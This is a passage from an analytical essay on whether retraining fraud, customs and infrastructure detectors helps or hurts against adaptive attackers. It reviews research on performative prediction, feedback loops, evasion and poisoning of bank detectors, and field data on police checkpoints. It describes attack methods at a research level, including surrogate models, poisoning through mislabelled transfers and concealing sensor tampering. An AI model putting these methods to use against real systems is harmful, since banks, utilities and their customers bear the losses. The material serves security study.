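Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply such a model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In their notation, a model with parameters *θ* leads to data with the distribution *D*(*θ*), and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the model's error, or loss, on a case *Z*. They then define two kinds of model that a bank might aim for:

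- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that it brings about itself: *θ*ₒ = argmin over *θ* of E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).
- A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that it has brought about, so retraining returns the same model: *θ*ₛ = argmin over *θ* of E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

One of their examples, recast as lending, shows how the two can differ. Two groups of borrowers would default 70% and 30% of the time if the bank's forecasts had no effect. Suppose that for each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the real default rate moves a tenth of a point in the same direction. Retraining settles on forecasts of 72.2% and 27.8%, which match the default rates they produce. The optimal forecasts are 75% and 25%. These are slightly wrong, since the real rates are then 72.5% and 27.5%, but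 they push the rates further from 50%, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict and lowers the average prediction error. "Optimal" here refers only to that error, and a bank or its customers might well prefer fewer defaults.

Fraud usually works in the opposite direction, because a forecast drives away the behaviour that it predicts. Suppose that the customs office gives the free port a weight in its model and retrains once a year. With no weight on the port, the next year's data would support a weight of 1. Each unit of weight that the office applies drives away enough fraud to lower that figure by *s*. Then

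new weight = 1 − *s* × old weight

and the result depends on how strongly importers respond:

| Strength of response (*s*) | Weight after each retraining, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69, settling at 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, without end |
| 1.2 | −0.20, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, with growing swings |

When importers respond weakly, the free port's value as a warning sign falls by a third and then stays at that level. When they respond strongly, the office is always a year behind, so it watches the port after the fraud has moved elsewhere and ignores it when the fraud returns.

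Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards around a single lowest point at a rate of at least *γ*. It must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most *β* as the model or the data change. And the data must not be too sensitive to the model: a change in the model may shift the data by at most *ε* times as much. If

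*ε* < *γ* / *β*

then repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. In the customs example *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is simply that *s* is below 1. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle, a point that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats.

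Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with credit records for 18,357 people. They let the simulated applicants alter 3 of the 10 features, including the number of open credit lines, to make default look less likely. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, but failed to settle when they were easy to alter. Only one of the sensitivities they tried met the guarantee's condition, but retraining also settled in some cases that did not meet it.

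A stable model may exist even when retraining does not find it. With *s* at 1.2, a weight of 0.45 would reproduce itself, but each retraining overshoots it. Such a point is easy to find when the model has a single weight but can be extremely hard to find when it has many. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the response passes the threshold, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows a fast method for finding one. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

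*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the customs office with *s* at 1 pools its last two years of data, the weight no longer alternates between 0 and 1 but goes 0, 0.50, 0.75, 0.38, 0.44 and so on towards 0.50. Fitting only the newest outcomes can therefore be a mistake when importers respond quickly, because those outcomes mainly reflect last year's rule.

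In each of these patterns, the system either loses some accuracy and settles, or swings back and forth, much as the spam filter did in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues. None of them is a steady decline. Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to attackers. The first is that the office learns the true outcome of every case, so there are no selective labels. The second is that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when the office uses it. This excludes attackers who get better with practice, the kind described in the fifth premise of the argument.

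### Speed decides who leads

Performative prediction also assumes that people respond to each new model before the next retraining. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, drop this assumption and let each side learn at its own pace. In their spam example, if a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. The filter's owner is then the leader, as in the security games, and the spammers follow. These roles reverse if the owner retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their messages once a week. The spammers then have to choose messages that will do well against the filter that those messages will produce.

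Following, or moving second, is often the better position. Zrnic and colleagues point out that it is never worse in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the example of the port with two lanes and one inspection team, if smugglers know the team's schedule, the team can at best hold the smugglers' expected gain to $1,000. If the team could see which lane they had chosen before it took up its position, it would catch every one of them.

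Most such situations are not zero-sum, and in some, both sides do better when the people being scored adapt more slowly than the rule-maker and so lead. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* gives an example using linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up weighted features. People try to raise their predicted outcome by shifting their features by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is 2 units and the true weights have a combined length of 1, the model's avoidable error is 0.40 when the rule-maker leads and 0.25 when the people lead. The people's average gain also rises, from 0.40 to 0.50. When they lead, they shift their features by only 1 unit, because a quickly retrained model would give less weight to features that they exaggerated more. A smuggling ring facing an office that reacted this quickly would likewise have reason to use a new route sparingly.

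A system that updates quickly can also be manipulated. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who sometimes log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then log back in once fares have risen. Attackers who poison a fraud model similarly feed it misleading behavior and then exploit its response.

Rapid retraining also takes resources. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied models pre-trained to handle many kinds of tables, such as loan records. The researchers took real spam data and simulated one to five rounds of manipulation. In each round, simulated spammers adapted to the current model, and the researchers then retrained it on the original messages plus the altered ones. The time and data needed for retraining rose rapidly with the number of rounds. Leaving the model's parameters alone and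 showing it examples of likely manipulation whenever it made a prediction took far fewer resources. The experiment did not test whether each round made evasion easier, and it gave the model the correct label for every altered message.

In practice, offices have to wait for the outcomes they use as labels. If a fraud takes three weeks to discover, retraining every hour won't help the model learn about it any sooner. The slowest step, often finding out what happened, therefore limits how fast a defender can adapt.

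### Launderers who infer a threshold

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) is mainly about how to get competing banks to share honest warnings about money laundering, but it also models launderers who learn from which transactions the authorities freeze. The launderers take the lowest risk score among the frozen transactions as their estimate of the threshold for freezing. They can then split large transfers, change the timing, use other routes or open new accounts. Each change has a cost, so they stop when further disguise is no longer worth it.

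The simulation used 1.4 million synthetic transactions over ten days, less than 1% of them illicit. The researchers trained detection models on the first eight days and let the launderers adapt during the last two. Against a fixed threshold, the launderers divided large transfers by a factor of 2.3 and cut the number of transactions by 35%. Detection quality, measured by how well the model ranked illicit transactions above legitimate ones, was 13.7% worse than without adaptation. It was 1.2% worse under Ni and colleagues' proposed mechanism, which rewards banks for early and accurate warnings.

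The 13.7% figure supports the fixed-rule reading of the argument, because the threshold that the launderers learned stayed the same. The comparison does not show the effect of retraining, because it is between a fixed threshold and a different system of incentives. The launderers in the study also know the risk scores of frozen transactions, whereas a real launderer sees only the freeze and would need a surrogate model to estimate the score.

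Ni and colleagues also note that freezing an account removes it from the transaction network, so later models cannot learn from what its owner would have done next. Aggressive enforcement therefore reduces immediate losses but leaves less data for retraining.

### When checks choose their own data

Feedback loops provide the strongest theoretical case for the fourth premise. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police patrols to places with a lot of recorded crime. The records are represented by an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day a ball is drawn and put back, and an officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

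Suppose that both areas have the same amount of crime. The patrols should then split evenly, but in this model the long-run split depends on chance and the starting data. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the areas differ even slightly, all patrols eventually go to the one with more crime. For example, this happens if a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first area and an 11% chance in the second.

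The outcome changes if some of the data do not depend on the patrols. Ensign and colleagues add crimes that residents report, and find that these weaken the loop without removing it. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the first area has about 48% of the crime but ends up with no patrols if there are no reports. Under their formula, it gets about 38% of the patrols if reports have 10% of the weight in the data, and 46% if they have half the weight. Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the input data can stop the loop and let the software learn the true rates.

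Cardholders' complaints give banks something like these reports. Customs offices rarely get any, so they are more exposed to a runaway loop.

The urn model has no attackers, and its crime rates never change. The problem gets worse when attackers can move. Suppose an office carries out 100 inspections a year, split evenly between two ports, and finds 3 cases of contraband at the first port (6%) and 2 at the second (4%). This is very weak evidence of a difference, because the counts would differ about four times out of five even if the true rate were 5% at both ports. But the model now ranks the first port higher, so all 100 inspections go there the next year.

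Some smugglers notice and switch ports. The contraband rate falls to 4% at the first port and rises to 8% at the second. The office makes 4 finds that year, all at the first port. Its combined records now show 7 finds in 150 inspections there, or 4.7%, compared with the old 2 in 50, or 4.0%, at the second. Retraining on these records sends the inspectors back to the first port, although the second has twice the rate of contraband. If the true rates don't change and the office finds about 4 cases every year, the recorded rate at the first port will approach 4.0% but stay above it, so the inspectors will keep being sent there.

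The loop would have been weaker if all the smugglers had left the first port. The office would have found nothing there, its records would have shown 3 finds in 150 inspections, or 2%, and the model would have sent the inspectors to the second port. A partial move is safer for the smugglers, since catching those who stay behind keeps the inspectors at the first port.

The office could protect itself by keeping 10 of its 100 inspections at the second port and choosing those shipments at random. A single find would lift that port's recorded rate to 5.0%, slightly above the rate that the office could expect to see at the first. But at a contraband rate of 8%, the chance that 10 inspections find nothing is

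0.92¹⁰ = 43%

so the office has a good chance of learning nothing in the first year. The chance of finding nothing falls to 8% over three years. To get it below 5% within one year, the office would need 36 random inspections, more than a third of its capacity. Exploration works, but with small samples it works slowly, and the smugglers can profit from the second port in the meantime.

In this example, tuning narrows the system's focus, makes the checks easy to predict and opens a gap that attackers can use, as the fourth premise describes. This happens because data from the second port is missing. If the office had learned the outcome of every shipment, the same retraining would have sent the inspectors to the right port after a year.

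### What one version reveals about the next

Retraining could also help attackers by giving them more than one version of the model to study. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) compared a model's outputs on the same inputs before and after an update, mostly using image classifiers. The differences let them infer properties of the data used for the update, such as which categories the new examples belonged to. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) found that comparing two versions of a language model can reveal text that its owner added to the training data between versions.

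In the customs example, an importer with access to the scores could send the four test shipments that reveal the model's weights, then send them again after the next retraining to see how the weights had changed. If the weight on the free port had risen from 1.0 to 1.6, the importer could guess that inspectors had recently found fraud on that route. If it had fallen after months of clean shipments, the importer would know that the poisoning was working.

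This information is more about the office's recent catches than about how to evade the new model. An attacker who can probe the latest version does not need the old one to evade it. Old versions are useful when they help an attacker predict the next one. For example, if an office's weight on the free port alternates between 0 and 1, an importer who has seen a few of these changes can book a route a year ahead. But most importers don't see scores, only whether inspectors opened the container. They would have to repeat the slow and costly search for each version, and would miss most small changes in the weights.

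### When an attacker's knowledge goes out of date

The best theoretical argument against the claim that tuning makes a system easier to attack is that attackers have to repeat their search after the system is retrained. In the spam example from Zrnic and colleagues, a spammer who adapts once a week to a filter that changes every few hours is always adapting to an old version. If an importer's ten-probe search takes seven months and the office retrains every six months, the rule will change before the search ends.

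Whether a safe route is worth finding depends on how likely each retraining is to close it. Suppose an importer spends $20,000 to find a safe route and earns $8,500 from each shipment sent that way. The importer sends one shipment a month, and the office retrains at the end of each month. If each retraining has a 50% chance of closing the route, the importer gets two shipments through on average and earns $17,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the search. If the chance is 10%, the importer gets ten shipments through on average and earns $85,000.

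Tuning can therefore make a system easier or harder to attack, depending on how fast each side learns, how much effort a new search takes and which outcomes the defender observes. A defender that rarely observes the relevant outcomes may gain nothing from retraining faster. An office that opens 1% of shipments at random will open one of this importer's about once every eight years. If it inspects nothing else on that route, retraining every month is unlikely to close the route any sooner than retraining once a year.

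## Laboratory attacks on learned detectors

Researchers can train a detector on old records of real payments or sensor readings, then attack it to measure how well the attack works without touching a live system. Formal models can't provide this measurement. A group at the Politecnico di Milano has run such attacks in detail for bank transfers, using records from an Italian bank.

### Evading a bank's detector

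Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, used about a million transfers made between 2012 and 2015. The records contained no known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones they had designed with fraud experts, which made up about 1% of the total.

A thief who has taken over a customer's account can't edit the detector's inputs directly. The bank calculates most of them from the customer's history, such as the total sent in the past 30 days or whether the recipient is new. The thief can freely choose only the amount and time of a transfer, because the money has to go to an account the thief controls. Methods borrowed from image recognition edit the inputs directly, so they would suit only an insider at the bank. In a side test where attackers could do this, two such methods succeeded at least 98% of the time, but only 16%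 of their attacks carried over to another model.

The simulated thieves in the main experiment used a surrogate model instead. They trained it on old transfers, gave it at least a month of each victim's history, and submitted only the frauds that it classified as legitimate.

They attacked six detectors: a random forest, in which many decision trees vote; XGBoost, which builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones; a neural network; a logistic regression model; an "active learning" system that combines a random forest with a search for unusual transfers; and Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores. The table gives the share of submitted frauds that passed. The ranges cover three patterns of theft, from twenty transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000.

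| Detector | Attackers know nothing about it | They have its training data | They know its features | They know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% | 100% |
| Neural network | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Active learning | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% | 100% |
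| Banksealer | 75–95% | 75–94% | not tested | 100% |

Having the bank's training data or knowing its features barely raised the attackers' success, and sometimes lowered it. Only full knowledge made a large difference. The 100% in that column follows from the set-up, because the surrogate is then an exact copy of the detector and any fraud that passes one also passes the other. Even the least informed attackers had useful data, since their old transfers came from the same bank. Carminati and colleagues did not test a surrogate trained on another bank's customers.

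Attackers with full knowledge of the detector did not always steal more money either. With five transfers of €15,000 per victim, attackers who knew nothing about the random forest stole €8.1 million, and those who knew everything stole €7.7 million. The fully informed attackers checked their planned frauds against an exact copy of the model, which rejected so many that they submitted only 32%, compared with 70% for the others. The random forest caught none of the frauds they submitted, but when attackers knew nothing about it, it caught at least one fraud against 68% to 93% of the victims. Against logistic regression, full knowledge raised the total stolen from €16.2 million to €23.2 million.

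In ordinary tests, logistic regression missed 54% of the artificial frauds and Banksealer missed nearly 90%, so attackers had little to overcome. The random forest missed only 4% in ordinary tests, but it missed about 60% of the frauds that attackers had chosen with a surrogate. A good record on past fraud is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will catch attackers who plan to evade it.

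These detectors did not change during the attack, so the experiment supports the argument as it applies to fixed rules but does not test the effect of tuning. Carminati and colleagues noted that banks often retrain their detectors on transfers they believe are legitimate, and that an attacker might exploit this.

### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Three years later, members of the same group tested that idea in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023). They simulated two months of theft from 30 customers at a time, while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. The attackers lost access to a customer's account as soon as the detector caught a fraud against that customer. Otherwise, they came back after each retraining with more and larger transfers.

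The attackers can't change the labels in the bank's records, but they can exploit the problem of selective labels. The bank reviews only the transfers that its detector flags, and the rest enter the next round of training as legitimate. Each successful theft therefore trains the model to treat similar transfers as harmless.

The study used most of the same detectors but replaced Banksealer with a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. The table shows the average amount stolen in two months when the bank retrained its detector every two weeks. The last column shows the amount stolen when the bank also used a defence that the researchers designed.

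| Detector | Attackers know nothing about it | They know everything | They know nothing, and the bank uses the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €55,000 | €294,000 | €4,000 |
| Active learning | €53,000 | €274,000 | €49,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €424,000 | €1,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €673,000 | €63,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €502,000 | €114,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €920,000 | €25,000 |

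As in the earlier study, partial knowledge did not consistently help attackers. Attackers without full knowledge tested candidate frauds on a surrogate and discarded about nine in ten, and 49% to 83% of those they submitted got through. The detectors eventually caught at least one fraud against each of 53% to 91% of the victims, but many thefts had succeeded by then.

The amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the detector and on how greedy the attackers were. Paladini and colleagues suggest that the detector gradually comes to treat the attackers' behaviour as normal. If so, this would explain how tuning on past outcomes could make a detector easier to attack.

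The growth has at least two other possible causes. The attackers aimed to raise the amounts by at least 20% to 40% each round, depending on their strategy. A stolen transfer that passes also becomes part of the victim's normal spending history, so a larger one a week later looks less unusual, even if nobody has retrained the model. When the attackers lacked full knowledge, their planted transfers made up only one or two in every 10,000 transactions, though a few mislabelled cases can still matter if the training data contains few others like them.

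### More retraining and less

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference in how well the attacks worked when the bank retrained weekly, about eight times over two months, and when it retrained every two weeks, about four times. This comparison comes closest to testing the same system after more and less tuning.

The main exception was the neural network when attackers knew everything about it. They stole €729,000 to €914,000 when it was retrained weekly, compared with €461,000 to €555,000 when it was retrained every two weeks. This fits the argument that more tuning makes a detector easier to attack. But the other five detectors showed no such increase under full knowledge, and neither did the neural network when attackers knew less.

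The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. Each figure is an average of three simulations with 30 randomly chosen victims. In another part of the study, two defences that had no consistent effect appeared to change the average amount stolen by as much as 46%. Paladini and colleagues attribute such swings to the choice of victims, so a 20% difference between the two schedules would be hard to tell from chance.

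The study also has no detector that the bank never retrains. A proper test would send the same attackers against three copies of one detector: one never retrained, one retrained on what the bank's own checks had found, and one retrained on the true outcome of every transfer. Comparing the first two would show what tuning does in practice, and comparing the last two would show how much of that effect is due to missing outcomes. None of the experiments described here does this, so they show how much attackers can steal from a retrained detector but not how much the retraining contributes.

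The defence in the last column of the table also retrains the model, but on different data. Before each update, the bank takes random legitimate transfers and changes the details that a thief could not copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection, while keeping the amount and the time. It then finds the altered transfers that the current model fails to flag, labels them as fraud and trains the model on them. Against attackers with no knowledge of the detector, this cut the average loss by 57% to 99% for five of the six detectors. For the sixth, the active learning system, the loss fell by only 6%, and against one type of attacker it rose by 32%. When attackers knew everything, including the defence, average losses fell by 24% to 76%.

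The defence increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%. Even without it, the detectors flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers, far more than the 1% that Carminati and colleagues thought a bank could inspect. The defence also relies on the bank knowing what kind of attack to expect. Two other defences, which screen the training data for outliers, did not help consistently, because the attackers had made their transfers look ordinary.

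Almeida argues for frequent retraining on the grounds that every exploit becomes training data. In these simulations, successful exploits did become training data, but with the wrong label. The bank did better when it added examples of fraud that it had labelled correctly, while doubling the number of updates made little difference.

### Learning from declined payments

Building a surrogate requires old records, and getting a victim's history usually requires malware on the victim's device. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a card thief who has neither the records nor the history. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, a method that tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, in this case a payment that goes through. Each attempted theft also tests the detector, so the attacker has to balance trying new patterns against using those that already work.

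The researchers trained random forests and neural networks on several datasets, including simulated payments and about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013. They also added a rule that blocked payments with extreme values. The table shows the share of frauds that succeeded, counted from the first attempt.

| Data and detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
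|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Simulated, random forest | Payment details only | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulated, neural network | Payment details only | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | A quarter of the features | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | A quarter of the features | 88% | 94% | 96% |

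These are running averages, so they understate how much the attacker learned. In the first row, 37% of the first 1,000 frauds succeeded, and 88% of the next 3,000 did. But control over all features includes the past activity of the customer and the shop, which a thief with a stolen card doesn't control. With control over the payment details alone, the attacker learned almost nothing useful about the random forest. The attacker's success rate after 4,000 attempts was 28%, compared with the 26% an attacker could get by imitating ordinary payments without learning.

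The neural network was much easier to beat than the random forest, although they had caught nearly the same share of ordinary simulated frauds (81% and 82% respectively). An organisation that compared them only on historical outcomes would have had no reason to choose the random forest.

The results on real payments are weaker evidence about actual card fraud than they seem. The published data don't include the features' meanings, so Lunghi and colleagues picked at random which ones the attacker could control. This random choice doesn't reflect that a real thief might be able to change the amount of a payment but not the age of the account.

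The detector did not change during these attacks. Lunghi and colleagues point out that thieves' patterns may stop working after an update, and the figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could help. If an update after every 300 frauds forced the attacker to start again from nothing, only about 600 of 4,000 frauds would succeed against the random forest in the first row, instead of 3,000. Against the neural network with the same control, about 2,880 would still succeed instead of 3,560, because the attacker learns so quickly. These estimates are upper limits on the benefit of making old knowledge useless, since a real attacker would probably keep some of what they had learned.

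The attacks would also use up many cards. Even in the first row, where the attacker ends up doing well, 1,000 of the 4,000 payments fail, and a bank may block the card after each failure. Lunghi and colleagues say their method is no immediate threat to real systems, partly because it does not account for limits on how often someone can attempt fraud without raising an alarm. They are now studying detectors that give more weight to features that attackers can't control or don't know, which would directly weaken the third premise of the argument.

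### Water and power

Anomaly detectors in water and power networks learn from normal operation rather than past attacks. A water company, for example, has few confirmed attacks, if any, to learn from. Its detector raises an alarm when the plant's readings no longer fit together as they normally do. In a concealment attack, someone interfering with the plant also falsifies sensor readings so that the detector receives data that looks normal.

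A simple example shows why this is harder than sending one false number. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 100 square metres. Every hour, the detector compares the change in the water level with the change that the flow meters imply, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.2 metres. An attacker pumps in an extra 30 cubic metres an hour to make the tank overflow, and falsifies the level gauge so that its reading stays constant. The flow meters imply a rise of 0.3 metres, so the alarm goes off within the hour. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must either falsify a flow meter too or pump more slowly. At 15 cubic metres an hour, the hourly mismatch is only 0.15 metres, and after eight hours the water is 1.2 metres higher than the gauge shows.

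Retraining could help this attacker. If the company later fits the detector to those eight hours as an example of normal operation, the detector may treat a mismatch of 0.15 metres as normal and allow another 0.2 metres beyond that. This is the same kind of poisoning as in the bank simulations. But the fourth premise does not apply here in its original form, because a detector trained only on normal readings has no past catches that could narrow what it detects.

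Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure. They ran no attacks but list two relevant threats to infrastructure detectors. Attackers could build a surrogate by querying a detector, or plant training data that makes the detector ignore a specific pattern. Ordinary tests may not reveal this flaw, because the test data does not contain the pattern.

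The review also cautions that attacks developed in office computer networks may not work easily against industrial equipment. AI tools can reduce the effort, but the attacker still needs to understand the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process and the particular site. This limits who can carry out a concealment attack, even if the mathematics is simple.

Thapa and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume they can experiment offline, get the data they need and test the system freely. Operators have to keep the plant running, have little time for testing, often depend on a supplier's closed software and can't tolerate many false alarms. The review lists frequent retraining among the requirements that make a promising defence hard to use under these conditions. A utility's detector may therefore stay the same for long periods, which gives an attacker more time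 to learn it. Operators also tend to set wide limits to avoid false alarms, like the 0.2 metres in the example, and these leave room for a slow attack.

### What real attackers lack

The main objection to these experiments is that they give attackers knowledge and access that few real attackers have. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for models specially trained to resist such attacks. It considers full-knowledge attacks impractical, because anyone with that much access to a company's systems probably has an easier way to do harm. It rates poisoning as unrealistic for a typical company, but evasion with partial or no knowledge as realistic.

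They support this with a simple calculation. Suppose that an ordinary model is right 95% of the time, that 1% of cases are attacks, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that all errors cost the same. Replacing it with a resistant model pays only if accuracy falls by less than

0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95 percentage points

even before the cost of training. The result depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same formula allows accuracy to fall by about 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and they single out banks and governments as organisations that should worry about these attacks. Those are also the organisations that run many of the systems in the argument.

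Observed attackers mostly seem to use simple methods. Raff and colleagues note that malware authors don't need machine learning, because they can get past antivirus software with off-the-shelf tools that scramble a program's code. They also cite a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Gradients are the calculations that guide many laboratory attacks. Most card thieves appear to ignore a cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new stolen card, according to earlier research that Lunghi and colleagues cite, whereas the thieves in the Milan experiments study a month of transfers.

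This shows that advanced attacks are rare, but not that they would fail. Thieves have no reason to build a surrogate while cruder methods still work. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies strengthen only their other defences. They also describe a surrogate attack on a commercial spam filter sold by Proofpoint. Outsiders built a copy of the filter using information it had added to e-mails, then used the copy to find messages that the original would let through. The outsiders reported the weakness to Proofpoint, and other parts of its detection system remained in place.

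Leaving human analysts out of the experiments is more defensible than it seems. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators see only the few payments that a system ranks as most suspicious. A thief who gets past the automatic checks therefore usually doesn't need to make a payment look natural to a person.

A bigger problem with the poisoning study is that it leaves out customers' complaints. Paladini and colleagues assume that theft from a victim stops only when the detector flags a fraud. Among attackers without full knowledge of the system, the largest average loss was almost €13,000 per victim over two months, which many account holders would notice. Their complaints would end the theft and correct the labels, perhaps in time for the next retraining. Poisoning is more plausible where no victim complains, as with the undervalued shipments in the customs example, but the study did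 not test such a case.

Raff and colleagues' proposed remedy for poisoning would not have stopped this attack either. They suggest digitally signing each record and its label, which would reveal any later tampering. In the bank simulation, the bank itself attaches the wrong label, so there is no tampering to reveal. Raff and colleagues' proposal to check random cases thoroughly is more relevant, but the attackers' transfers are rare. If they make up two in every 10,000 transfers, a random check of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

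Raff and colleagues also treat retraining as a defence because it puts an attacker's knowledge out of date. They suggest that even quarterly retraining helps. This defence works best against an attacker who keeps reusing one method. The simulated bank thieves adjusted their transfers after every update, and updating the model twice as often did little to stop them.

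## Field experiments on people learning how enforcement works

The thieves in the Milan simulations were computer programs, and their designers decided how quickly they learned. Three field experiments measured how drunk drivers in India, fish sellers in Chile and smartphone users in Kenya responded once an authority started to check or score them. The researchers in each experiment assigned different kinds of enforcement at random, so differences in behaviour between its groups are probably due to the enforcement rather than to the places or people.

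### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, studied a campaign of breath-test checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Before the 223 police stations in the study were randomly assigned to groups, each police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers, here called roads 1, 2 and 3. At 75 stations, police then held every checkpoint on road 1, on the best day of the week. At 72 stations, they rotated among the three roads on random days. The other 76 stations ran no campaign. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one, two or three times a week, for one to three months.

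A fixed checkpoint is a simple version of a risk-ranking system that sends every check to the highest-scoring location, although here a police chief ranked the locations by judgement. Drivers had almost no experience of such checks. Surveyors visited stations without a campaign on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven.

Rotating checkpoints worked much better than fixed ones. Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 35% in the areas with rotation, and night deaths fell by 36%. With fixed checkpoints, the estimated falls were 8% and 22%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. A typical station area had about one night accident a month, so rotation prevented roughly one every three months. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17% and 25% as the effect of rotation, but in the body those are the effects of all the checkpoints together, averaged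 over two kinds of police team.

The advantage of rotation is clear for accidents, where chance alone would produce such a large gap only about 1% of the time, but the gap in deaths could easily be due to chance. Banerjee (2017) publicly registered the trial nearly six years after the last checkpoint, so the registry entry cannot show which outcomes the researchers had planned to examine.

The number of drunk drivers caught shows the learning more directly. Police caught about 1.3 per checkpoint on average. The catch fell by 0.10 per week of the campaign at fixed sites, or one driver per checkpoint over ten weeks, but by only 0.01 per week at rotating sites. Each extra checkpoint per week also lowered the catch by about 0.5 drivers at fixed sites and had almost no effect at rotating ones. Drivers seem to have learned mostly from their own trips. If news had spread quickly by word of mouth,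 the catch should have dropped sharply in the days after each checkpoint, but Banerjee and colleagues found no such drop.

In the week after the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one last checkpoint on road 2, where stations with a fixed checkpoint had never checked. Only 109 did so. Stations that had run no campaign caught 1.95 drunk drivers on average. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63% fewer, as expected. Stations with a fixed checkpoint caught 32% fewer, although this estimate is imprecise. If drivers had just moved from road 1 to the next best road, these stations should have caught more than stations with no campaign.

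### What the drivers believed

To explain this pattern, Banerjee and colleagues treat drunk driving as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which someone chooses repeatedly among several options and learns about an option only by trying it. Each evening, a driver who has been drinking takes one of the three roads or stays at home. The immediate value of taking road *r* is

*dᵣ* − *π* × *λᵣ* × *c*

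where *dᵣ* is the benefit of driving drunk on that road, *π* is the driver's estimate of the chance that a campaign is under way, *λᵣ* is the estimated chance of a checkpoint on that road during a campaign, and *c* is the cost of meeting one. A trip also has some value as a source of information, since it may show that a road is safe.

Drivers update *λᵣ* after each trip. If a driver's initial belief carries as much weight as *n* earlier trips, *a* of which met a checkpoint, *λᵣ* starts at *a*/*n*. After another trip it becomes (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1) if there was a checkpoint and *a*/(*n* + 1) if there wasn't. Banerjee and colleagues fitted the model to the accidents and catches and estimated that drivers initially put the chance of a checkpoint on road 2 at 12%, a belief with the weight of about eight trips. Meeting one checkpoint there would raise the figure to 21%, and one clear trip would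 lower it to about 11%.

On roads 1 and 3, the initial beliefs of drivers in the model had almost no influence. A single checkpoint would convince them that police were there every night of the campaign, and a single trip without one would convince them that police were never there. Drivers were much slower to change their minds about how long a campaign would last. They believed it had a 21% chance of ending each night, which fits what senior officers said about earlier traffic campaigns, when police held only one or two checkpoints.

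These beliefs explain what happened around the fixed sites. After meeting a checkpoint on road 1, drivers expected others on road 2 and avoided it. They had always thought road 3 less risky, so they soon tried it, found no police and kept using it. But several of the estimates are rough. The weight of eight trips, for instance, has a standard error of ten.

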